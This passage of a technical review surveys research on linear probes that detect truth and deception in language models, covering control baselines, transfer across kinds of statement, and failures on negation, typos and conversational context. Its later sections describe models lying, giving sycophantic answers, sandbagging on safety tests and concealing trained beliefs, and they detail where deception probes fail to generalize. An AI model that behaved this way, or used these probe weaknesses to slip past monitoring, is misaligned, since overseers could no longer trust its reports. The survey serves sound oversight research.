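Another common control is to shuffle the labels and fit the probe again. A linear probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred random labels perfectly, so this control checks that such overfitting doesn't produce a good score on test data. When Mishra and colleagues shuffled their labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 with the real labels. They concluded that the probes were detecting correctness and not some spurious structure.

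That conclusion is too strong, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including any cue. In the worked example, shuffling would also bring the probe down to chance, even though the probe trained on the real labels gets most of its score from what the user expects. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on models of brain recordings, makes this point explicitly. Its probe for Alzheimer's disease fell from 0.836 to 0.503 when the labels were shuffled, which established that the probe depended on the labels but did not rule out other kinds of confounding.

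Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, made random labels more informative by giving them some structure. They were studying probes that identify parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs. Nothing about grammar helps with this task, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

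selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones (the control task), a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer, which can learn more complicated rules, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's high accuracy gives much less information about the model, because the probe could learn almost any assignment of labels to words. This is one reason to prefer linear probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's assumption that representations cannot themselves carry what is needed for the control task. If they can, a high control score may not be due to the probe.

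Researchers can adapt the control for memorised words to test whether a probe relies on a cue they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will let the model recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position, so a probe trained on them can use position but nothing else. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

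Removing the cue from the training data is better still. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to do this for features of an answer such as its length. The researchers add the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and train the probe to detect whether that word fits. Each answer can then appear under both labels, so neither its length nor the added word predicts the label. A linear probe can't combine the answer and the word by itself, so it can succeed only if the model has already compared the word with some assessment of the answer. That assessment could still depend on how familiar the answer sounds, because the design doesn't remove cues that the model itself uses.

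### How a truth direction could arise

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model trained to predict text represents truth along a direction because false statements tend to occur together, so tracking truth helps with prediction. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. In a collection of news articles, annotators judged whether each event had happened and marked about 2% as definitely false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would have been if false events were spread randomly across the articles.

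Ravfogel and colleagues tested the idea on a very small transformer. Each training text contained two facts, such as a country with its capital and a person with a nationality. In a share ρ of the texts both facts were correct, and in the rest random words replaced both answers. A model that can tell whether the first fact is correct knows how far to trust its memory for the second. With many possible answers, this saves on average

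H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per text. The saving is a full bit when half the texts are correct but only 0.08 when 99% are.

Even at 99% the model learned to use it, though slowly. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps and at first predicted the correct second answer whatever came before. After about 7,500 steps, a linear probe could suddenly separate true texts from false ones, and around the same time the model became less confident after a false first fact. The model retrieves the memorised answer and compares it with the one in the text. If they match, the two largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. A normalisation step then rescales all vectors to the same length, which amplifies whatever else a short vector contains, including the prediction for the next fact. True and false texts became linearly separable only after this rescaling.

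Larger models behave in some ways as this account predicts. When two false sentences preceded a factual one, Llama-3-8B assigned the correct answer about a fifth of the probability it did after true sentences. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences tended to restore some of that probability. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possibility and don't expect large models to use exactly the same one.

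In the small model, "true" means "matches the answer that usually follows this subject". If large models learn truth in a similar way, the direction that encodes it should be reliable for common facts, but it would mark a popular misconception as true and be of little use on a question the training text never settled. It should also depend on context. The small model tracks truth because this helps it predict the rest of the passage, and when it reaches the second subject, its activation encodes whether the first fact was true. A probe applied late in a conversation might similarly pick up the reliability of earlier statements as well as the truth of the current one. Post-training adds another uncertainty, because it can reward things other than predicting which falsehoods occur together. The encoding might well survive, but the training pressure that produced it would no longer maintain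 it.

The account gives less reason to expect a single truth direction for all subjects. Even when Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on ordinary sentences, they used one kind of fact at a time, such as where people work. They left open whether a truth direction learned from one kind of fact would work for another.

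## Transfer between sets of true and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, ran an early test of whether a truth probe carries over from one kind of fact to another. They collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics they took true statements from a table and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, so "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, holding out each topic in turn. The probe was nonlinear, a small neural network with three hidden layers.

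On average, the probe labelled 71% of statements correctly in OPT-6.7B, an early open model from Meta, and 83% in Llama-2-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. In OPT, it was right 81% of the time on cities and companies, but only 62% on chemical elements and 61% on animals. The same kind of classifier reached 54% when trained on the activations of the older model BERT, so cues in the wording that any language model would register can't explain much of the result.

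### The failure on "not"

Changing the form of the sentences reduced the probes' performance more than changing the topic did. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes of this kind on affirmative statements and tested them on statements containing "not". *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a summary of the work, reports that the probes failed to generalize to these statements in LLaMA-30B.

*The Geometry of Truth* suggests why a probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. Beijing and China often occur together in text, and a model may represent such close associations along some direction. The probe can learn to use this association as a cue for truth, because "Beijing is in China" is true. But the association is also present in "Beijing is not in China", which is false, so the cue is misleading when a statement is negated. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in *Truth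 is Universal* (2024) that models represent truth in two dimensions, one of which depends on whether the statement is negated. Their classifier distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

A model's activations still seem to distinguish true from false statements when the statements are negated. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that the direction fitted on the original statements in Llama-3.1-8B failed on negated ones, but new probes fitted on the negated statements did as well as those fitted on the originals. In 2026, Mishra and colleagues found that their medical probes still tended to reject correct sentences that contained an explicit negation.

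### A shared structure that grows clearer with size

Marks and Tegmark looked for a common truth direction in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Their statements followed fixed templates and included 1,980 of the form "x is larger than y", 1,980 of the form "x is smaller than y", and others about the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words. They plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation.

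In the smallest model, statements comparing numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" occurred. The 13-billion-parameter model separated true comparisons from false ones, but the direction from false to true for "larger" statements was opposite to that for "smaller" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions were the same. Directions also shifted relative to each other across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. The false-to-true directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, at right angles in middle layers, and the same in later layers.

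Frozen probes showed the same trend. In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison correctly labelled more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words. The two sets have no obvious topic or vocabulary cue in common. The probes might still have relied on probability, since true sentences are often more probable than false ones, so Marks and Tegmark trained another probe to tell likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual text. That probe did worse than guessing on some of the sets where true sentences are improbable. For example, Llama-2-70B ranks "France" as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". The truth probes must therefore have used something besides probability.

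Marks and Tegmark subtracted each dataset's average activation before probing it, so these results concern the direction and not the cutoff.

A broader, informal comparison on Llama-2-13B-chat used about 1,500 linear probes and 18 datasets, including some on the sentiment of reviews or the subject of news articles. Among probes at middle and late layers, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the new dataset. The 80% threshold is fairly lenient. If the directly trained probe is right 90% of the time on two-way questions, the threshold is 72% accuracy, and guessing, which is right 50% of the time, would recover 56%.

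### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested a wider range of truths on the chat model Llama-3.3-70B. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 1,200 statements of each of the first four kinds below. The fifth kind consists of 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing ethics dataset, each followed by a verdict.

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
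| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | "This is wrong", of a wrong action | "This is not wrong", of the same action |

Each statement appeared as the assistant's reply, for example to the request "Please tell me a fact", and the probe's input was the average activation over the reply. Linear probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out statements of the kind they were trained on, and they also worked well on the other four kinds. For instance, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical claims. The researchers chose the layer and the fitting method partly for how well probes transferred among these same kinds, so the scores are slightly inflated. However, that choice is unlikely to explain such strong transfer.

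They then built two sets of lies. The first contains sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with an introduction from a user who claimed expertise and named a preferred answer. If the model had first chosen A but switched to D to match the user, its reply counted as a lie. In the honest counterpart, the same user preferred A and the model answered A. The model switched on 8.5% of questions, more often when it had been unsure of its first answer, so some of these "lies" could be reasonable deference to an expert. The probe results were much the same when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly.

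The second set uses statements from Azaria and Mitchell, preceded by an instruction to the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user therefore expects false statements, so a true one counts as the lie.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both sets, close to guessing, though probes on the base versions of the models did somewhat better on sycophantic lies. Probes built to earlier researchers' designs also failed. Because the reversed set's labels run opposite to literal truth, a probe that followed literal truth should have scored close to 0 there, and one that followed the user's expectations should have scored close to 1. These probes did neither consistently. A probe trained on the reversed set scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which means it tended to rank false statements as more honest than true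 ones. This would be expected if it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it scored highly on every one. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that the probes trained on single datasets had failed to find it.

However, a direction that works everywhere in their data can't represent literal truth, because it has to rank true statements as honest in the ordinary sets and as dishonest in the reversed one. A linear probe can't change its sign to suit the instruction, so it must use something the model has already computed, such as whether a statement fits what the user asked for. Truth is easy to confuse with following instructions in this way, as von Klinski and colleagues found with answers in the wrong brackets.

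### Why failed transfer does not rule out a general direction

A two-dimensional example shows why the pooled probe can succeed where probes trained on a single topic fail. Suppose that true statements about geography have activations at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), while true statements about medicine are at (0, 1) and false ones at (0, −1). A difference-of-means probe trained on geography has the direction (2, 0). It gives every medical statement a score of 0, so its AUROC on medicine is 0.5. A probe trained on equal numbers of both has the direction (1, 1), which gives all true statements a score of 1 and all false ones a score of −1.

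A general direction therefore existed, but neither single-subject probe came near to finding it. Comparing the two probes would not have revealed it, since their directions are at right angles. The failed transfer did not rule out a single direction that works for both subjects.

In the same example, the model has two unrelated features, one for each subject, and the direction (1, 1) adds them up. If true and false statements about law differed only in a third number, the pooled probe would do no better than guessing on them. Ying and colleagues say their general direction may be a sum of this kind. They trained their pooled probe on examples of every kind they tested it on, so its scores don't measure how well it would do on a new kind. More varied training seems to help. They cite Liu and colleagues (2024), whose probes lost about 25% in accuracy on new data when trained on one dataset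 but transferred well when trained on more than 40.

### Erasing directions to see what remains

To separate general directions from specific ones, Ying and colleagues repeatedly fitted a probe and removed what it had found. If v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the removal replaces every activation x with

x′ = x − (v · x) v

All activations now score zero along v, so the next probe's direction must be at right angles to v. The researchers first did this with probes trained on all the datasets together. The first probe's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on a test about insider trading, and the next four probes also did well across the datasets. Each of several independent directions can therefore separate honest from dishonest statements of every kind in the collection.

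They then removed the directions that all or several datasets shared, and trained probes on one dataset at a time. Most of these probes could still classify the kind of statement they were trained on but performed close to chance on the others. This looks like evidence that each kind of truth also has directions of its own, but some of those directions may be unrelated to truth. If Gemini's false definitions had a pattern that its false facts lacked, a probe could use that pattern to classify definitions but not other statements. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that generated statements may contain such patterns.

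A second test used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to tell true from false in a chosen dataset. The researchers erased one kind of truth, then fitted new probes to every kind. The probe for the erased kind did no better than guessing. The other probes were still almost perfect on their own kind, but they no longer transferred to all the kinds they had worked on before. A probe might still transfer to two other kinds and fail completely on a third, and which transfers failed depended on which kind had been erased.

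If all five kinds had relied on a single direction, erasing it for one would have erased it for the rest. Near-perfect transfer between two kinds therefore does not prove that they share just one direction, nor does failed transfer prove that they share none. Ying and colleagues estimate that most directions are shared by three to six of their datasets. The estimate rests on a simplified model in which a probe's performance is the sum of contributions from each shared direction, so the exact numbers matter less than the overlap. This overlap does not show that the language model uses these directions, and steering along the general one made its answers slightly worse.

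### Typos, translation and unusual word order

Haller and colleagues tested whether a probe can still distinguish true from false statements when the sentences look strange. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, refitting the probe for each change. They trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models from four families, with up to 70 billion parameters, using Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three sets of questions and answers.

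As a measure of strangeness they used perplexity. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens) )

In Llama-3.1-8B, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original Azaria and Mitchell statements. AUROC fell as typos, punctuation and odd word order raised the statements' perplexity. (A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if choosing among ten equally likely ones.) Translating the statements lowered AUROC sharply even though perplexity hardly changed. Haller and colleagues call the result a collapse and conclude that models learn shallow knowledge tied to familiar phrasing.

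The size of the effect varied more than that conclusion suggests. The decline was steepest in the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, which seems at odds with Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes transfer better in larger models. In Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, the neural-network probes' decline was not clearly different from zero on any of the four datasets.

Some of the decline may come from the method. The researchers chose the best layer for the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, though another layer might have worked better for those. Random typos can also change what a sentence means. If a typo turns the atomic number of hydrogen from 1 into 4, the sentence becomes false but keeps its "true" label.

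Haller and colleagues also tested whether the model itself could still tell which altered statements were true. They asked it directly, with six worked examples in the prompt, and compared the probabilities it gave to "correct" and "incorrect". In Llama-3.1-8B this measure fell faster than the probes' scores. If typos make a sentence's meaning less clear to a model, its judgments become less accurate, and even a probe that read them perfectly would score worse. The probes' scores fell just as steeply on questions the model had answered correctly in a standard test, but that test used the original wording. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the state itself becomes less distinct in garbled text, but much weaker evidence that probes misread a state that is still there.

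None of the alterations is an ordinary paraphrase. Haller and colleagues say they would have preferred natural rewording but that it is hard to automate without changing the meaning.

### Statements that come earlier in a conversation

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, varied the text around statements without changing the statements themselves. They placed 5,202 true and false statements on six topics, including negations, in short conversations where an assistant asserts them. Using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, they trained a probe on the activation of the conversation's last token and always tested it on a topic that was not in its training data.

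Probes trained on bare statements worked quite well on conversations that ended with the true or false claim, but very poorly when unrelated small talk followed the claim. Training on conversations instead did not help if those conversations also ended with the claim.

The failure does not necessarily mean that the model's assessment of the claim changed. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation at the claim's last token is the same in the short and long conversations, and a probe reading it there would give the same score in both. The assumption that the last token of the whole conversation would encode the model's assessment of an earlier claim did not carry over. That assessment is of little use for predicting small talk.

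Ichmoukhamedov and Martens found a partial remedy in a fixed closing phrase that prompts the model to consider truth and lies in the conversation. Adding this phrase to the end of both the training and the test conversations greatly improved transfer to the longer conversations but slightly worsened transfer among the short ones. A control phrase about counting letters also helped, but less. Part of the gain therefore came from making all the conversations end alike, and part from prompting the model to consider truth and lies. Because the phrase prompts this judgement, a probe used with it no longer measures only what the model represents unprompted. The researchers also subtracted the average activation for each format and topic, and they point out that a probe used on a single real conversation would need another way to set its cutoff.

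### Style, specialty and exam

The medical experiments of Mishra and colleagues come closest to natural rewording. They trained probes on 400 questions from the American licensing exam, each with a right and a wrong answer in textbook prose, and tested them on 100 others in four styles. To test medical specialties, they trained on seven and tested on eight others, in five random divisions of 351 questions. They also used 500 questions each from two other sources: the Indian entrance exams and the medical parts of MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. These are the average drops in AUROC across the four models, which had between 2 and 8 billion weights:

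| Change | Drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | 0.03 |
| A patient's words | 0.05 |
| Internet slang | 0.08 |
| Clinical shorthand | 0.14 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues call the truth direction "largely robust" to style and argue that the brittleness Haller and colleagues found doesn't extend to broad changes of style. The perplexity of their clinical shorthand was about seven times that of the textbook prose, yet the frozen probes still ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than not. But the probes originally scored only 0.275 above guessing, and the shorthand removed about half of that advantage. The comparison with new exams also makes the probes look more robust to style, because the researchers could pick the best layer for each style but had to keep the original layer for new exams. With other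 rules for choosing the layer, the average drop for style ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, which is less than the drop for the Indian exams but not clearly less than the drop for MMLU.

Some of the loss came from narrow training, since probes trained on an equal mix of the four styles recovered 0.06 on average in the three new ones. The original probes also worked to some degree on 84 questions that members of the public had written, with an AUROC of 0.70 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.68 in Llama-3-8B, but only 0.61 and 0.54 in the two smaller Gemma models.

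The Indian exams remain the hardest case to explain. Mishra and colleagues had a model rewrite 100 of the questions in the American format while keeping the answers word for word. The AUROC stayed at 0.56, so the question format was not the cause. By elimination, they suspect the way the exams' wrong answers were written, but they did not test that directly.

Each of these prompts ended by asking the model whether the answer was medically correct. Like the closing phrase used by Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, this question prompts the model for a judgment at the point where the probe reads its activations. In the two larger models, the probability the model gave to "Yes" ranked the answers about as well as the probe did. The probe's good transfer across styles may therefore be due in large part to the question.

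### What a transfer score can settle

Good transfer to a new set of statements rules out any cue that is missing or reversed in that set. Marks and Tegmark's move from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary therefore rules out many cues, but it can't rule out one that every set shares. The fictional statements of Ying and colleagues hint at such a cue. Probes trained on facts about the real world group "Peter Pan can fly" with true statements. The model may represent the sentence as a claim about the story, but the probe might equally be detecting agreement with what the usual sources assert, which would separate true from false in all five kinds of statement.

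Poor transfer is harder to interpret. The cause may be the direction, the place in the model where the probe reads activations, the labels, or how well the model processes the statements, and a frozen probe's score alone can't distinguish between these. The score does show whether the probe would have worked on the new statements, provided the test keeps the original cutoff. Subtracting each dataset's average effectively changes that cutoff.

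Almost all of these experiments also test a model on statements that researchers or another model wrote, sometimes presenting them as the tested model's own replies. The main exception is the sycophantic answers, which the model produced itself, and on these the probes trained on ordinary truths performed close to chance. A model's activations may differ between recognising a false sentence and producing the same sentence to please or mislead a user.

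## Transfer between kinds of lying and deception

Truth probes are meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as false, but an auditor who suspects dishonesty wants to know whether the model is deceiving someone. Suppose a buyer asks an AI sales assistant whether a used car has been in an accident. The assistant could mislead the buyer with a true statement, such as "It passed its inspection last month." If its records are wrong, it could also give a false answer, such as "No, never," without being deceptive. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, points out that language models can deceive with misleading statements that are not false. A truth probe could classify every such statement correctly and still miss the deception.

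A deception label describes a whole situation, including what the model knows and what it is trying to make the listener believe. Researchers can build such situations in many ways, and each gives a probe different cues to learn.

### Probes trained on paired instructions

The best-known deception probe comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained it on Llama-3.3-70B with pairs of instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and the other to pretend to be a dishonest one. The same true statement follows both instructions, written as if the model were saying it and cut off before the end, as in "The blue whale is the". The probe is a logistic regression that predicts which instruction came before these words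 from their activations at layer 22 of 80.

Because the words are identical, the activations can differ only through what attention carries over from the instruction. The sentence stops before it becomes true or false, so the probe can't succeed by detecting whether it is true. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues hoped that the remaining difference would represent an intent to finish the sentence deceptively. That difference could also be something simpler, such as a trace of the instruction's wording.

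Researchers tested the probe on the model's own replies in three settings. In role-play scenarios, the model plays a character with a reason to lie. In an insider-trading scenario, it acts as a trading bot that uses a confidential tip against company policy and then has to account for the trade to its boss. In the third setting, the model sandbags, deliberately doing badly on a safety test. The probe scored each reply by averaging over its tokens. Its AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, so it transferred well from the unfinished factual statements it was trained on.

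They set a cutoff intended to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies unrelated to deception, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at that cutoff. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at AISI and could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the cutoff using individual token scores pooled across the chat replies, although the probe judges a reply by its average token score. When Cooney and colleagues set the cutoff using whole replies, the share caught fell to 73.2%. The new cutoff must be higher, since it catches fewer lies, so the original must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs.

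A probe that raises few false alarms on ordinary chat may still often flag honest replies in unusual situations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, rebuilt the probe on Gemma-2-9B and found that it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about the Boeing 737 MAX from a model instructed to protect Boeing's reputation.

### Mixed results in later tests

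An informal follow-up used replies released by Apollo Research to train probes on five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe learned from one of the three settings (role-play, insider trading or sandbagging) rather than from paired instructions. The mean AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out replies from the same setting, but 0.468, slightly below chance, over 30 tests on the other two settings. In every model, the probe trained on role-play usually scored deceptive sandbagging replies as less deceptive than honest ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

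Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, also used paired instructions, with 306 facts, to build five probes for Llama-3.1-8B. The probes differed in fitting method and in how they combined tokens. One of the two test sets, AI Liar, has 27 scenarios, each in an honest and a deceptive version. The question and answer are identical in both versions, and only the background information in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) makes the answer honest or deceptive. The other set has 371 role-play scenarios in which the background stays the same and the answer changes. Most of the probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on one of these sets, but none exceeded 0.706 on the other.

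A somewhat larger model did no better in a test by Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on labelled lies in Mistral-Small-3.1, which has 24 billion weights, and tested them on four other kinds of lies. The logistic regression probes did fairly well when the model had to convince a user that it was human, for example, scoring 0.76 and 0.84 for two layers. They scored only 0.14 and 0.13 when the model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. The average over all four kinds was 0.47, compared with 0.93 for probes trained and tested on the same kind. The comparison isn't exact, because the probes that scored 0.93 used activations from after a follow-up question about deception, but their score suggests that the model's activations distinguished lies from honest replies within each kind.

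By contrast, *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer in a model with only 1.5 billion weights. Probes trained on lies about any one of three kinds of fact had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about each of the other two. But all the lies followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template.

| Model | Training examples | Test examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
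| Llama-3.3-70B | Paired instructions | Role-play, insider trading, sandbagging | 0.96 to 0.999 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Paired instructions | Ten sets of deceptive and honest replies | 0.689 on average |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Paired instructions | AI Liar and role-play | Mostly above 0.95 on one, at most 0.706 on the other |
| Five models, 1 to 9 billion weights | One of Apollo Research's settings | The other two settings | 0.468 on average |
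| Mistral-Small-3.1, 24 billion weights | Labelled lies | Four other kinds of lie | 0.47 on average |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Lies about one topic | Lies about other topics, same template | 1.000 |

### Model size, data or definition

Model size probably accounts for some of these differences. On sandbagging, the paired-instruction probe scored above 0.96 in Llama-3.3-70B but only 0.518 in Gemma-2-9B, although the smaller model may also sandbag less knowingly. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion weights. System prompts told the models to lie about trivia questions they could answer correctly. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

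But model size can't explain the gap that Bajwa and Poesio found, because they applied the same probes to the same model. A large model doesn't guarantee good transfer either. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the paired-instruction design on Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Apollo Research had used. They had it answer factual questions both truthfully, as an ordinary assistant, and in the character of a flat-earther, a medieval physician and 13 others whose views contradict established facts. When each reply appeared under the system prompt that had produced it, the probe's AUROC was 0.862. In this test, the system prompt alone reveals whether a reply is true or false, so they also placed the true and false replies under the same character's prompt. The AUROC fell to 0.438. The AUROC of a probe trained on Apollo Research's role-play scenarios fell less, from 0.941 to 0.819.

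The probe trained on paired instructions seems to have relied heavily on the instruction. It could also do this in training, because the two classes differed only in the instruction.

Other features of the data can have a similar effect. In the informal test on small models, the role-play replies were free dialogue and the sandbagging replies were answers to multiple-choice questions. Probes trained on sandbagging scored 0.99 to 1.00 at separating held-out sandbagging replies, even in the model with 1 billion weights. These scores are suspiciously high for such a small model, and an incidental feature of the answers may explain them.

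The choice of layer may also matter. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained a probe on role-play and tested it on sandbagging in Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the informal test on the same model. They read the activations about halfway through the model, while the informal test read them a little over a quarter of the way through. Moustafa and colleagues also saw a ranking reverse between layers. For wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions, their logistic regression probe scored 0.64 a fifth of the way through the model and 0.31 two-thirds of the way through. A reversed ranking at one layer is therefore weak evidence about how the model as a whole represents deception.

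The tests also differ in what counts as deception. In AI Liar, the answer never changes, so a probe that detects only whether the answer is true cannot distinguish deceptive examples from honest ones. A probe that detects only the background has the same problem in the role-play set. A low score on either test could therefore mean that the probe reliably detects a state other than the one the labels describe.

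Cooney and colleagues found that a change in the kind of lie can be enough to make the paired-instruction probe fail. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest replies that a detector classifies correctly. The probe's median was 0.85 on the lies about trivia, but 0.52 on models trained to hide some behaviour or belief, such as an assumption about the user's gender. Training was not the only cause, because the probe also did little better than guessing when a system prompt told an ordinary model to keep the same secret about gender.

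Lie detectors made by fine-tuning whole models can also fail to transfer between kinds of lie, as linear probes do. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to answer whether they had just lied. In Gemma 3 models, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but only reached about 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Training on a model's false denials of one ability transferred well to deliberately bad chess moves, which also involve feigned inability, but training on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lie did.

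### Four hypotheses about how deception is encoded

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) looks for the cause of such failures in the geometry of the activations. It uses Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion weights and tests four hypotheses:

- A single direction carries deception.
- Deception occupies a subspace, so that several directions are needed together.
- Deceptive activations lie within a cone, which contains all the mixtures of a few directions in positive amounts.
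- The probe is only a proxy for entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token.

The single direction did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80. The entropy hypothesis also failed, since the correlation with entropy never exceeded 0.454 and removing whatever entropy could predict changed the AUROC by at most 0.004. Within each domain, no direction differed significantly from what shuffled labels produced, yet probes that used five or more directions recovered the distinction. The paper concludes that many features encode deception, each too weak to pass the test by itself. That is compatible with linear probes working well, because a linear probe can add up many weak features in one score.

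The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on several styles averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen. This training worked about equally well in models with 4 and 27 billion weights, so narrow training data explains better than model size why larger models had at first seemed more fragile. Success on new styles doesn't show that a probe will recognise a new kind of deception, and transfer between domains also failed in these models. The paper attributes that failure to geometry rather than a poor choice of layer.

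### Aiming a probe at one type of deception

If deception takes several forms in a model, one could train a probe for each form instead of a general detector. Natarajan and colleagues wrote paired instructions for 16 types, including bluffing, concealment, exaggeration and outright lying, and tested the resulting probes on ten sets of replies from Gemma-2-9B. The original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. Using separate validation examples, they picked the single best probe for all ten sets, which raised the average to 0.721. Picking the best type-specific probe for each set raised it to 0.797.

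A probe for dishonesty under pressure gave the largest gain, raising the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697 on a set where models deny known facts under pressure, often to protect an employer. For sandbagging, a probe for concealment raised it from 0.518 to 0.657. These probes still scored far below ones trained directly on each set, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets.

The 0.797 is also a best case, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe by its results on the test set. The probe that did best on one half of a test set was also the best of the 16 on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% by chance. So the differences between probes were partly real, but choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples of the deception one wants to catch. They also generated new examples of each type and tested the probe meant for it. That probe beat the original probe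 in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8. Someone who knew which type to expect would often, but not always, do better with a matching probe.

Natarajan and colleagues also compared 2,000 probes that differed in instructions, training facts, layer and choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the facts for 2.5%. The researchers conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of what the model says. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but probes that detected only traces of the instruction's wording would show the same pattern. The instruction alone separates the positive examples from the negative ones, so rewriting it changes what the probe learns. When Cooney and colleagues trained on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data, the median balanced accuracy on lies about trivia fell from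 0.84 to 0.81.

### Restricting a probe to some components

Yoo and Skapars propose changing which part of the activation a probe can use. Using the role-play set, they computed the top 100 principal components in Llama-3.1-8B, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. Probes trained directly on each new setting worked well within these components, so the distinction was still decodable there. The probe trained on role-play had learned a direction that didn't work in the new settings.

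They then searched for components that would carry over, adding one at a time. They always fitted the probe on role-play, but chose the component that most improved its AUROC on labelled examples from the new setting. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. An auditor without labels could not run this search, so the result, like the best-case choice of type-specific probes, shows only what is possible.

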